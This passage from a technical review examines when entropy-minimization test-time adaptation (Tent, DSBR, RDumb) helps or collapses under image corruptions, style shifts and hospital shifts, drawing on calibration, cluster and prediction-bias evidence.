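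The AUC over all inputs recovers to 0.98. Nearly all the correct predictions now belong to the right-hand class, whose center is six units from the threshold, so they are even more confident than the errors, which lie around two units away. Within the left-hand class the AUC is 0.04, so its few correct predictions almost always have higher entropy than its errors. A high AUC therefore does not guarantee that the errors lie near the boundary, where the cluster view requires them to be.

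### Average entropy and severity in real networks

Wang and colleagues plotted entropy and classification loss for CIFAR-100-C. Both rose with the level of corruption, and their rank correlation was strong. They concluded that entropy can estimate the degree of a shift without labels or source data. These results support only the first relation.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured the first two relations on the same data. They trained linear heads on the frozen features of four convolutional networks and tested them on CIFAR-10 images with six corruptions at five severities. They estimated accuracy without labels as the share of predictions above a confidence threshold. These estimates were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, so confidence still predicted accuracy well over a whole dataset. But the AUC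 of confidence for separating right predictions from wrong ones fell from 0.883 on clean images to 0.815 on corrupted ones.

For a single image, confidence can be a poor guide even to severity. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*, added nine types of corruption to microscope images of tissue and cells. For each image, they compared the model's confidence at every pair of severities, including the clean version. Across 13 networks, confidence was higher on the more corrupted version in about 35% to 55% of pairs, even though corruption made the error rates 1.8 to 2.8 times as high. If confidence changed at random, the figure would be 50%.

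Accuracy and reliability can even move in opposite directions. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. They tracked changes in entropy separately from changes in the quantity

|correct − confidence|

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confident right answer and an unsure wrong answer both give low values. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the match between confidence and correctness worse. Sui and colleagues deliberately chose questions whose answers changed under corruption, so their results show that this can happen but not how often it happens on ordinary images.

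### Ranking and calibration as severity increases

Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that uncertainty estimates get worse under distribution shift. More recent studies show more clearly how the ranking of predictions changes.

Kalita and Singh also tested 14 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. On clean images, the AUC of confidence was 0.920. On CIFAR-10-C, with 19 corruptions and all five severities combined, it was 0.835, and the AUC of entropy was 0.837. Under the four types of noise, the difference between the two highest class scores had an AUC of 0.753, compared with 0.921 on clean images. Average confidence under noise exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. Because these figures combine the severities, they show that corruption weakens the ranking but not how much it weakens from one severity to the next.

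The noisy images still contained information about which predictions were wrong. Blurring an image slightly removes some of the noise, and predictions that changed after blurring were more likely to be errors. A score based on these changes reached an AUC of 0.878 under noise. Kalita and Singh then combined such stability measures with confidence. The combination helped considerably when they trained it on labeled noisy images, but barely helped when they trained it on other families of corruption.

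In an extreme case, the ranking can reverse. Kalita and Singh attacked four of the networks with tiny image changes chosen to cause errors. The AUC of confidence fell to 0.10 on these images, so confidence was usually higher for wrong predictions than for right ones. This resembles the left-hand class at a shift of 4, although ordinary corruptions are not chosen to cause errors.

Rabanser and Papernot compared severities directly, using a different measure, the selective-classification gap. This is the amount by which a model's accuracy on its most confident inputs falls short of what a perfect ranking would give. If a model with accuracy a answers only for its most confident fraction c of inputs, a perfect ranking would give an accuracy of 100% when c is at most a, and a/c otherwise. In the two-Gaussian example, answering for the most confident 75% of inputs gives an accuracy of 99.9% on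 the source data but only 83.3% after a shift of 2, although a perfect ranking would still give 100%.

On CIFAR-10-C, the gap widened over the three severities that Rabanser and Papernot tested. They concluded that rejecting uncertain inputs no longer isolates the easy ones. But the gap partly reflects the number of errors. A model that ranked its predictions at random would have a gap of 10 points at c = a if it were 90% accurate, and 50 points if it were 50% accurate. A wider gap therefore doesn't by itself prove that the AUC has fallen.

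Stronger evidence comes from Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*. They adapted networks to CIFAR-10-C with Tent and computed the calibration error separately for right and wrong predictions. Both errors rose steadily with severity. The definition of calibration error makes this result more informative than it first appears:

- Among right predictions, accuracy is 100% by definition. Their calibration error is the amount by which average confidence falls short of 100%.
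- Among wrong predictions, accuracy is zero. Their calibration error is simply their average confidence.

Right predictions therefore became less confident as severity increased, and wrong ones became more confident. The same happens in the two-Gaussian example. As the shift grows from 0 to 2, the average confidence of right predictions falls from 98% to 96%, while that of wrong predictions rises from 75% to 87%. When two groups' averages move closer together, the AUC usually falls, though it also depends on the spread within each group.

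Some of the overconfidence comes from Tent itself. Nam and colleagues found that the calibration error on images with Gaussian noise tripled between the start and the end of adaptation. But entropy minimization also tends to raise the confidence of correct predictions, so it probably isn't why their confidence falls as severity increases.

The same severity number also means something different for each corruption. After Tent adapted a model to images at severity 5, with a temperature chosen on source data, the calibration error was 9.0% for brightness changes, 25.0% for Gaussian noise and 31.5% for impulse noise. An average over corruption types at one severity therefore mixes cases where confidence is still fairly informative with cases where it is badly misleading.

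### How the gain from entropy minimization changes with severity

In the two-Gaussian example, adaptation can help more even as entropy becomes a worse guide to error. With a steep classifier, the gain from adaptation grows from 5.7 percentage points after a shift of 1 to 20.7 points after a shift of 1.9, while the AUC before adaptation falls from 0.90 to 0.83. Just past a shift of 2, the gain turns into a large loss, although the AUC has barely changed.

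Batch-normalized networks also gained substantially from adaptation under severe corruption on CIFAR-10-C. Guha Majumdar and Saha found that adaptation helped most with noise and least with weather corruptions. They explain that weather and digital corruptions often left the unadapted model fairly accurate even at high severity, so there was less room for improvement. Kalita and Singh found that confidence was most misleading under noise, so the largest gains occurred where confidence ranked the unadapted model's predictions poorly.

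These gains say little about entropy, however, because new normalization statistics alone produced nearly the same pattern.

The entropy step itself may add more at high severity. On CIFAR-10-C, it added about 1.1 points averaged over all severities in Guha Majumdar and Saha's study, and 3.0 points at severity 5 in Wang and colleagues' study. But the studies differ in more than severity, and Wang and colleagues let the model finish adapting before they scored it on these images, which would favor Tent.

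Under Gaussian noise, Niu and colleagues' entropy weights also improved on Tent more at severity 5 than at severity 3, so entropy apparently still helped identify useful inputs at the highest severity.

Networks with group or layer normalization offer a cleaner test because they don't use batch statistics, so any change in accuracy comes from the entropy step. In the earlier comparison at severity 5, entropy minimization lowered the average accuracy of the group-normalized ResNet-50 by 6.0 points but raised that of the layer-normalized vision transformer by 17.7 points. Results at one severity can't show a trend, but these show that the effect of entropy minimization under the same corruptions can depend on the network.

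The starting error rate doesn't determine whether adaptation helps either. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Tent lowered the error from 56.1% to 45.6% on a shift from computer-generated to real images of objects, but raised it from 71.3% to 79.8% on a shift from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers. Yet Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 improved greatly from an even higher starting error.

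*On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) comes closer to relating the gain to the quality of the entropy signal by measuring how well the entropy objective aligns with the classification task. This alignment was positive on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, and Tent improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions of each benchmark. Average gains ranged from 14% to 23% and were larger on benchmarks with stronger alignment. Gains of this size probably include the effect of new normalization statistics, and three benchmarks are too few to establish a general relationship.

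The same paper also reordered the ImageNet-C images so that similar ones arrived together. As the order became more extreme, the alignment fell and eventually turned negative. Tent then failed to improve accuracy on any of the 15 corruptions and lowered accuracy by 12.65%. In these tests, Tent succeeded when the alignment was positive and collapsed when it was negative, but the collapse was caused by the order of the images, not the severity of the corruption.

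These studies don't show whether the gain from entropy minimization falls where the AUC falls, because none measured both at each severity for the same network. A test would need the AUC of the model after it receives new normalization statistics, because Tent starts from that model's predictions. Kalita and Singh measured unadapted networks, and new statistics might restore part of the ranking. The test would also need to measure the gain relative to new statistics alone.

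Such an experiment could help distinguish the cluster view from the confidence view. If clusters matter most, the gain should grow with severity as long as the errors lie near the boundary, then drop sharply once the boundary no longer lies between the cluster centers. If correct confident predictions matter most, the share of errors that adaptation corrects should decline more gradually as those predictions become less reliable.

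## How the type of shift decides whether clusters stay apart or merge

The 1-to-5 severity scale for corruptions doesn't apply to shifts such as a new hospital, a different drawing style or a new mix of classes. Even among corruptions of the same severity, entropy minimization can help a network on one type and ruin it on another. This may be because some shifts leave each class in its own cluster, while others merge the clusters of different classes.

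### Digits

An early example comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained a network on SVHN, the photographs of house numbers, and adapted it to three sets of handwritten digits:

| Target | Error without adaptation | New statistics | Tent, ten passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 18.2% | 15.7% | 8.2% |
| USPS | 19.3% | 18.0% | 14.4% |
| MNIST-M | 39.7% | 39.7% | 36.8% |

On MNIST, most of the gain came from the entropy step, unlike on the CIFAR benchmarks. In the opposite direction, from MNIST to SVHN, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%, as mentioned earlier.

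MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds. Tent removed only 7% of the errors there, compared with 55% on MNIST. This fits the cluster view if the backgrounds make the clusters for different digits less separate, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure the clusters, and the network also made twice as many errors on MNIST-M as on MNIST before adaptation.

The failure on SVHN doesn't mean that its images lack class information. A method that trained on labeled MNIST and unlabeled SVHN images together reached an error of 38.7%. Both directions used the same two datasets, so the outcome depends on how a particular source network represents the target.

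### Hospitals, fog and prediction bias

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace failures like this to merging clusters. Their explanation has four steps:

1. After source training, each class occupies a compact region of feature space, and the decision boundary runs between the regions.
2. The shift moves some clusters toward their neighbors and partly across the boundary, which stays fixed. Clusters of different classes merge.
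3. The classifier now predicts some classes too often and others too rarely. This prediction bias exists before any adaptation.
4. Entropy minimization treats the merged region as one cluster and tightens it. More inputs move to the dominant class, which increases the bias for the next update, until the model collapses.

They tested this on WILDSCamelyon, a set of 455,954 small images of breast tissue from five hospitals with different stains, scanners and laboratory procedures. The task is to decide whether an image shows a tumor. They also used ImageNet-C. Their ResNet-50 had group normalization, so new batch statistics played no part in the results. The table shows how often it predicted one class in each of four cases:

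| Shift | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 to 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 2 to 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

In both cases of collapse, the class that came to dominate the predictions was already far too common in them. Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog makes many images look like geysers.

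As with digits, the direction of the shift mattered. The network trained at hospital 2 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 64.2% at hospital 5, while the network trained at hospital 5 had 90.0% at hospital 2.

Niu and colleagues had blamed collapse on a few images with very large gradients. To test this, Nielen and colleagues ranked images by the size of their gradient before adaptation, then adapted on one part of the ranking at a time. Shifts that caused collapse did so whichever part they used, and the other shifts remained harmless. They conclude that large gradients are an effect of collapse. The experiment suggests that the cause lies in the shift as a whole, though it doesn't rule out that an image with a small initial gradient produces a large one later.

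### Giving every predicted class equal weight

Their remedy, Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), changes only the weight of each image in the entropy loss:

loss = (1/B) Σ H(x)/(K·P(ŷ))

Here B is the number of images in the batch, K is the number of classes, ŷ is the class predicted for image x, and P(ŷ) is a running estimate of how often the model predicts that class. The estimate starts at 1/K for every class. After each batch, the new value is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the class's share in the batch.

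If the model predicts "normal" for 85% of images and "tumor" for 15%, each normal prediction gets a weight of 0.59 and each tumor prediction gets 3.33. The two predicted classes then have the same total weight. The method discards no images and needs no source data.

The table gives the results for the ResNets on four medical datasets, averaged over all combinations of source and target:

| Dataset | Balanced accuracy before | Tent | DSBR |
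|---|---|---|---|
| WILDSCamelyon (tissue, five hospitals) | 87.4% | 87.9% | 96.5% |
| Histopantum (tissue, four types of cancer) | 86.6% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| MammoBench (mammograms) | 59.4% | 58.8% | 62.7% |
| GliomaMRI (brain scans, three classes) | 42.9% | 44.3% | 44.0% |

On WILDSCamelyon, Tent's accuracy fell to about 50% (chance level) for many pairs of hospitals but improved for others, a difference that its average doesn't show. DSBR came close to the best possible accuracy on every pair.

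On ImageNet-C at severity 5, DSBR with a slower running average raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 31.4% to 49.7%, compared with 32.2% for Tent. With a vision transformer, DSBR raised accuracy from 39.8% to 64.9%, compared with 51.9% for Tent. The network also predicted classes more often that it had almost stopped predicting. For example, wolf spiders made up 0.11% of the images but almost none of the original predictions. Their share of predictions rose to 0.05% with Tent and 0.14% with DSBR. The gain in accuracy suggests that many of the individual predictions were right, although a realistic share alone doesn't show this.

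### Had the clusters merged or only crossed the boundary?

These results support the third step of the explanation, that the bias comes before the collapse, but they don't establish the second step, because a bias can also arise when clusters move without merging.

At hospital 5, 50.4% of images showed tumors but the network predicted "tumor" for only 15.0%, so at least 70% of the tumor images must have been on the wrong side of the boundary. The same calculation gives a minimum of 26% at hospital 4.

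The two-Gaussian example with centers at −2 and 2 can reproduce both recovery and collapse while the clusters stay four standard deviations apart. Entropy minimization recovers after a shift of +1.35, which puts 63% of inputs to the right of the threshold, but collapses after a shift of +2.5, which puts 85% there. The hospital results show the same pattern, so they can be explained without the clusters merging.

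The shared displacement described by the alignment view could explain the fog result in a similar way. If the displacement raises the score of "geyser" the most, the network will predict that class too often, even if the images of each class still form separate clusters. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) reports a related failure in dividing images into foreground and background. Entropy minimization amplified whichever prediction was in the majority, which the paper attributes to a drift shared by both classes.

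Reweighting can correct the two-Gaussian example without moving the clusters apart. After the shift of +2.5, the few inputs to the left of the threshold get more than five times the weight of those to the right. With a steep classifier, this moves the threshold right until the classifier predicts both classes equally often. The threshold is then at 2.5, in the middle of the gap, and the error is 2.3%.

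Reweighting finds the best threshold even when there is no gap between the classes. With centers at 0 and 2, it moves the threshold from 0 to 1, but the error is still 16% because the classes overlap. A method without labels can therefore reach high accuracy only if the classes overlap little in its final features. DSBR's 96.5% accuracy on WILDSCamelyon shows that the tissue images still contained nearly all the class information. This accuracy alone doesn't show that the classes were distinct before adaptation, because DSBR also changes the features.

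In an appendix, Nielen and colleagues report a ranking measure that gives better evidence about the starting features. It is the probability that a randomly chosen tumor image has a higher tumor score than a randomly chosen normal one. (The AUC in earlier sections compared right and wrong predictions instead.) Moving the threshold doesn't change this probability, so it measures only how well the scores separate the classes.

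| Dataset | Ranking before | Ranking after DSBR | Gain in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WILDSCamelyon | 97.0% | 98.8% | 9.1 points |
| Histopantum | 94.1% | 93.9% | 3.3 points |
| MammoBench | 61.3% | 62.6% | 3.3 points |

On WILDSCamelyon, the unadapted networks already ranked 97% of such pairs correctly, but their balanced accuracy was only 87.4%, so much of the problem was a misplaced boundary. The classes did overlap somewhat, since DSBR also reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 3.0% to 1.2%. On MammoBench, the scores hardly separated the classes, and reweighting could do little. But those networks were only 69% to 76% accurate on new images from their own training datasets, so much of the overlap didn't come from the shift.

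The 97% is an average over 20 pairs of hospitals, and the collapses may be concentrated in the worst pairs. The three pairs with a starting accuracy below 65% could have an average ranking score as low as 80% if all the other pairs were perfect. Nielen and colleagues don't give the score for each pair, so the clusters may have merged to some extent between hospitals 2 and 5.

Their accuracy figures for individual hospital pairs also need some caution. The listed accuracy for the shift from hospital 2 to 4 is 92.2%, but a network that predicts "normal" for 62.8% of these images can't exceed 87%. The 92.2% and 62.8% figures probably come from different training runs.

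### What the plots can show

The direct evidence for merging is a set of two-dimensional plots of the features. Nielen and colleagues made them with t-SNE and UMAP, which compress many dimensions into two while trying to keep neighboring points close together. They colored the background using a nearest-neighbor classifier fitted to the plotted positions. They report no measure of cluster separation in the original feature space.

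*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that t-SNE plots can't establish whether clusters have stayed apart or merged. For any dataset with clusters, the paper constructs another with an arbitrarily small silhouette score that produces exactly the same t-SNE plots. This works because adding a constant to all the squared distances doesn't change t-SNE's output. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 unit apart and points in different clusters are 3 units apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9 and the silhouette score is 0.67. Adding 1,000 to both squared distances gives distances of 31.64 and 31.76 and a score of 0.004, but the plot stays the same.

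A plot can also hide real clusters, and this error matters more for a claim that clusters have merged. Bergam and colleagues added a single point at the overall mean of two well-separated Gaussian clusters in many dimensions, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. They also prove that arbitrarily small changes in the distances between points can produce a completely different plot.

In a small experiment in *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (2023), colleagues saw plots of features from four networks trained on MNIST, three with an accuracy above 90% and one with about 70%. They identified the worst network about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for guessing, so the plots contain some information. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that t-SNE and UMAP are the most suitable methods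 for identifying clusters. But it warns against interpreting the distance between clusters, and claims about merging depend on that distance.

*Adapt in the Wild* measures bias in the features by averaging the features of a batch, passing the average to the classifier head, and calculating how far the entropy of the resulting prediction falls below its maximum. If the head favors no class, this prediction should have maximum entropy. Under Gaussian noise, the bias measured before adaptation rose with each level of severity, which supports the claim that bias comes first.

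This measure can't distinguish merging from displacement either. In the two-Gaussian example with a slope of 4, a shift of +1 raises it from zero to 0.60, out of a possible 0.69, although the clusters stay just as far apart. A clearer test would train a new head with labels on the frozen features of hospital 5 and measure the density between the classes. Shi and colleagues' retrained heads recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy on tissue images from the same collection, but not for the hospital pairs where Tent collapsed.

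### The same corruption in different networks

If fog itself merged the clusters, one would expect it to cause trouble for most networks. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* reports results for Tent on individual corruptions at severity 5. The table includes two networks with different types of normalization, neither of which uses batch statistics:

| Corruption | ResNet-50 before | ResNet-50 after | Vision transformer before | Vision transformer after |
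|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 34.0% | 1.3% | 54.7% | 67.4% |
| Reduced contrast | 36.3% | 40.3% | 49.0% | 67.2% |
| Pixelation | 29.2% | 49.5% | 53.2% | 66.8% |
| Snow | 40.3% | 12.8% | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Frost | 47.0% | 13.4% | 30.1% | 31.8% |

Whether a corruption leads to collapse depends on the network and the method as well as the images. The ResNet-50 collapsed on fog, but the transformer did not, and a ResNet-50 with batch normalization reached 61.8% with Tent. EATA raised the first ResNet-50's accuracy on fog to 58.3%, so the foggy images were still usable for that network.

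The type of corruption matters even within one network. The ResNet-50 started at similar accuracies on fog and reduced contrast, but adaptation had opposite outcomes on the two. It did worse on pixelation than on snow or frost before adaptation and far better afterward. Prediction bias might explain these differences, but only fog has a published pre-adaptation figure.

Results near the point of collapse can also depend on incidental details. With this type of ResNet-50, Tent averaged 20.9% over all corruptions in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* and 32.2% in Nielen and colleagues' experiments, although both networks started at 31.4%. Nielen and colleagues attribute their higher baseline results to how they installed their software.

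### Changes of style

PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Office-Home has four similar groups of everyday objects, including clip art and product photographs. In both, researchers train a network on one group and test it on the other three. The averages in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* show moderate gains from plain entropy minimization and smaller gains or losses from two methods that filter by entropy:

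| Dataset | No adaptation | Tent | SAR | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 72.3% | 75.0% | 73.3% | 72.5% |
| Office-Home | 59.1% | 61.1% | 59.8% | 52.3% |

The filters let through many wrong predictions. On PACS, DeYO adapted on 28% of the images, but only 15% of all images were both selected and correctly classified, so just over half of the selected predictions were right. On Office-Home, 49% of the predictions selected by EATA were right, compared with 59% for SAR and 63% for DeYO.

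Those figures are no better, or only slightly better, than the unadapted network's average accuracy. On ImageNet-C, 60% to 67% of the predictions selected by the same three methods were right, while the unadapted networks were right on less than 40% of the images. Low entropy thus seems to be a much weaker sign of correctness under a change of style than under corruption. The comparison is indirect, because the models keep changing while the methods select images, and EATA and DeYO don't select by entropy alone.

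Tent's gains on both datasets suggest that entropy minimization can help despite wrong low-entropy predictions. This counts against the confidence view but doesn't directly support the cluster view, since nobody measured the clusters in these experiments.

Filtering can still help with other changes of style. On ImageNet-R, EATA's rules lowered Tent's error (see the section on the confidence view). *Adaptive Debiasing Tsallis Entropy for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) instead corrects for prediction bias in CLIP and uses a different measure of entropy. It raised accuracy from 77.7% to 81.4% on ImageNet-R and from 50.6% to 65.5% on ImageNet-A, the set of difficult natural photographs. The amount of bias didn't predict these gains. Measured bias was almost as low on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet-R, and it was highest on a set of sketches, where accuracy rose by 5.2 points. However, the datasets also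 differ in their number of classes.

Shifts are harder to handle when an incidental feature, such as color, stops correlating with the class. On ColoredMNIST, where digit color was a misleading clue, Tent lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 56.5%, and accuracy on the worst combination of class and color fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Features on such data may form clear clusters that reflect color more than digit shape, and tightening them would make the errors worse. On Waterbirds, which pairs birds with misleading backgrounds, Tent raised average accuracy from 81.8% to 83.6% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 55.0%.

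### Changed class frequencies

Collapse can also occur when the clusters are initially unchanged. If test images arrive class by class instead of in random order, the unadapted network produces the same features for them (apart from any effect of new batch statistics, which cause the problem described for mean-centering), and only the mix of classes in each update changes.

With batch normalization, *Adapt in the Wild* found that Tent lowered a ResNet-50's average accuracy on class-sorted ImageNet-C images from 18.0% to 2.1%. Nielen and colleagues compared random and class-sorted images for networks that don't use batch statistics:

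| Network and method | Random order | Class by class |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Tent | 32.2% | 30.3% |
| ResNet-50, DSBR | 48.8% | 38.2% |
| Vision transformer, Tent | 51.9% | 53.0% |
| Vision transformer, DSBR | 64.4% | 42.2% |

Sorting the images by class made little difference to Tent but removed much of DSBR's advantage. With the transformer, DSBR fell below Tent. Equal weighting treats any class the model predicts often as overpredicted, so when most of the current images really belong to one class, DSBR reduces the weight of correct predictions. Averaging the class frequencies over more batches raised DSBR's class-sorted results to 46.8% and 56.2%.

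In the two-Gaussian example, with centers at −1 and 3 and only 10% of inputs in the left-hand class, plain entropy minimization stopped with the threshold in the gap between the clusters. Equal weighting would push a steep threshold past the gap and almost to the center of the larger cluster, raising the error from 1.7% to nearly 40%.

### Types of shift compared

An empty cell in the table means that no study discussed so far measured that property for that shift. Some rows combine results from different networks.

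| Type of shift | State of the clusters | Link between entropy and error | Outcome with Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN to MNIST | | | Error falls from 18.2% to 8.2% |
| MNIST to SVHN | | | Error rises from 71.3% to 79.8% |
| Hospital 2 to 4 | At least 26% of tumor images across the boundary; separation not measured | | Predicted shares move close to the true ones |
| Hospital 2 to 5 | At least 70% of tumor images across the boundary; merging shown only in plots | | Collapse |
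| Gaussian noise | Closer together but mostly identifiable on CIFAR-10 (Athreya and Rosen) | AUC of 0.75 for noise in general on CIFAR-10 (Kalita and Singh) | Stable at severity 3 on ImageNet-C |
| Fog, severity 5 | | | Collapse or a large gain, depending on the network |
| Style (PACS, Office-Home) | | Weak: filters select many wrong predictions | Gains of 2 to 3 points |
| Misleading color (ColoredMNIST) | | | Accuracy falls from 63.5% to 56.5% |
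| Images arriving class by class | Same starting features if the network doesn't use batch statistics | | Collapse with batch normalization; little change from random order without it |

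## What happens to the clusters when adaptation continues

Clusters can stay as tight as before while the predictions get much worse. In the two-Gaussian example, shifting all the features by the same amount doesn't change the silhouette score, yet entropy minimization corrects the errors after a shift of +1 and collapses after a shift of +2.5. The two shifts leave the clusters in different places relative to the boundary.

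### Fifty thousand steps of Tent

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press and colleagues looked for this pattern in a deep network by running Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps, far longer than most adaptation experiments. They used the 185 corrupted datasets in ImageNet-C and two similar benchmarks with other corruptions, ImageNet-C̄ and ImageNet-3DCC. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are nearly alike, so they analyzed only 16 broad classes, which cover about a fifth of the images.

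They grouped the target features into 16 clusters with k-means and tracked two quantities:

1. *The silhouette score*, defined earlier, which is high when clusters are compact and far apart. Here it describes the clusters that k-means found, not the true classes.
2. *The shift distance*, which measures how far the clusters lie from the source classes. Let c_j be the center of cluster j and m_k the average feature vector of class k on clean images. The shift distance pairs each cluster with a different class so that the average distance is as small as possible:

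D = min_π (1/16) Σ_j ‖c_j − m_π(j)‖

Here π ranges over all one-to-one pairings. In the two-Gaussian example, the shift distance starts at about 1 after the smaller shift and falls to zero as the errors disappear. After the larger shift, it starts at about 2.5 and keeps growing.

Accuracy first rose to a peak and then fell, and the number of steps before the peak depended on the dataset. Press and colleagues compared the changes before and after it:

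| | First phase: accuracy rises | Second phase: accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | Rises in over 98% of cases | Rises in over 98% of cases |
| Shift distance | Changes little, sometimes falls | Grows considerably |
| Correlation with the change in accuracy | 0.70 for the silhouette score | −0.79 for the shift distance |

Clusters keep tightening after accuracy starts to fall, so tighter clusters go with better predictions only in the first phase. The cluster view explains that phase well, but cluster quality alone can't distinguish success from failure. The clusters' position relative to the fixed head also matters, as proposed in the alignment view.

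The correlations are across datasets, not across moments within a run. The correlation of 0.70 means that datasets whose clusters tightened more also tended to gain more accuracy, but it doesn't show that tightening caused the gain.

Both measures can also be misleading. K-means can find compact clusters that mix several classes, and the pairing in the shift distance uses no target labels, so a cluster of cats could lie close to the source average for dogs. The shift distance can also grow without affecting any prediction. Doubling the length of every feature vector moves the clusters away from the source averages but doesn't change the predicted classes if the head's offsets are small. This may explain how Tent moved features away from the clean ones in Wang and colleagues' plots while improving accuracy.

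### How the same objective can help and then harm

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) reproduced both phases in a model small enough to analyze. It has two Gaussian classes in two dimensions, a normalization layer and a linear classifier without an offset. The shift rotates the data slightly and adds noise, mostly across the direction that separates the classes. Tent adjusts only the two normalization scales. Accuracy rose and stayed high when the variance of this noise was 4, but at a variance of 25 it rose at first and then collapsed as the classifier turned toward the noise direction.

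A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a steep classifier measures the features along one direction, where each class has a standard deviation of σ and the class centers lie at dσ and −dσ. The earlier formula makes the expected entropy proportional to the density at the boundary, which is

e^(−d²/2) / (σ√(2π))

The error rate depends only on d, but entropy falls if either d or σ grows. The most accurate direction maximizes d, so turning slightly away from it barely reduces accuracy. If the turn increases σ enough to lower entropy, entropy minimization continues past that direction.

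Without the rotation, the small model has class centers at −1 and 1 and a variance of 1.25 along the line between them. Turning away from this line lowers the entropy when the variance across it exceeds 6.25, which is true for the noise level of 25 but not for 4. If the centers are at least two standard deviations apart along the line, small turns raise the entropy however large the noise is. A gap between the classes therefore protects against this kind of drift as well, at least near the best direction.

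The second phase doesn't always occur. In the *RDumb* experiments, Tent didn't collapse on CIFAR-10-C even after 100 million images. This might be because the dataset has only ten classes, with wider gaps between them, but nobody has tested this.

### A late drift or an early fault

Nielen and colleagues object that the failure in *The Entropy Enigma* begins before adaptation, when the shift merges clusters and biases the predictions. The growing shift distance is not enough to tell whether they are right, since in the two-Gaussian example with a shift of +2.5, it grows because the boundary started on the wrong side of a cluster.

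The explanations are also more similar than they first appear. In an appendix to *The Entropy Enigma*, Press and colleagues compare Tent with expectation-maximization, a clustering algorithm similar to k-means. The usual algorithm keeps the points fixed, whereas Tent also moves the features. In a simulation with movable points, well-placed starting centers led to the right clusters. With displaced centers, the clustering looked good at first but later mixed the classes, so a poor start can cause a failure that only appears late.

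The small model from *RDumb* supports part of each explanation. Its data are symmetric and its classifier has no offset, so it predicts both classes equally often throughout, and its failure can't come from prediction bias. But the classes overlap from the start, and this overlap makes the best direction unstable.

Several observations would help tell the explanations apart in real networks:

| Observation | If the fault precedes adaptation | If the features drift during adaptation |
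|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies predicted before adaptation, in runs that later fail | Already skewed | Can be close to the true ones |
| A new head trained with labels on the starting features | Inaccurate, if clusters have merged | Accurate |
| A long run that gives every predicted class equal weight | No late decline | Accuracy still falls as the shift distance grows |
| Returning to the starting model | The same failure soon recurs | The early gain returns |

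Training a new head at several points during the run would also show what kind of damage occurs. If the new head stays accurate while the original fails, the clusters have moved but the classes remain separate, whereas if both fail, the classes have mixed.

Partial evidence suggests that adaptation can do the second kind of damage. On WILDSCamelyon, the tissue images from five hospitals, Tent lowered the share of tumor-normal image pairs ranked in the right order from 97.0% to 93.9%. The share ranked in the wrong order roughly doubled, even though average balanced accuracy rose slightly. The hospital pairs where Tent collapsed may account for most of the damage.

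The timing also differs. On severe fog, Nielen and colleagues' network concentrated its predictions on one class within a few hundred batches, without the long decline that a slow drift would produce. An early fault seems to explain this result better than slow drift does. That explanation is less convincing for runs that improve substantially before they fail, unless the starting bias also predicts when the decline begins.

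### Resetting the model

If drift builds up over many steps, the simplest remedy is to discard the updates before they do much harm. *RDumb* restores the source-trained parameters every 1,000 steps. Between resets it uses ETA, a version of EATA that keeps the entropy weighting and the skipping of redundant inputs but drops the penalty for moving the parameters away from their starting values.

To test long runs, Press and colleagues built a benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions. Each run has 7.5 million images, and one corruption slowly fades out as another grows. They chose the severities so that an unadapted ResNet-50 stays at roughly the same accuracy throughout. The table gives average accuracy at three levels of difficulty:

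| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalization statistics | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| ETA with resets (RDumb) | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

The method in the last row is ETA with resets. ETA alone collapses, but with resets it gains 3 to 11 points over new statistics. The early benefit evidently returns after each reset, as the drift explanation predicts. But the corruptions also change during each run, so resets may help partly by removing adjustments to earlier corruptions.

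Resetting works because adaptation raises accuracy faster than it later lowers it. On the corruptions set aside for tuning, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then declined gradually. Resetting too often wastes more of the run on relearning. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000.

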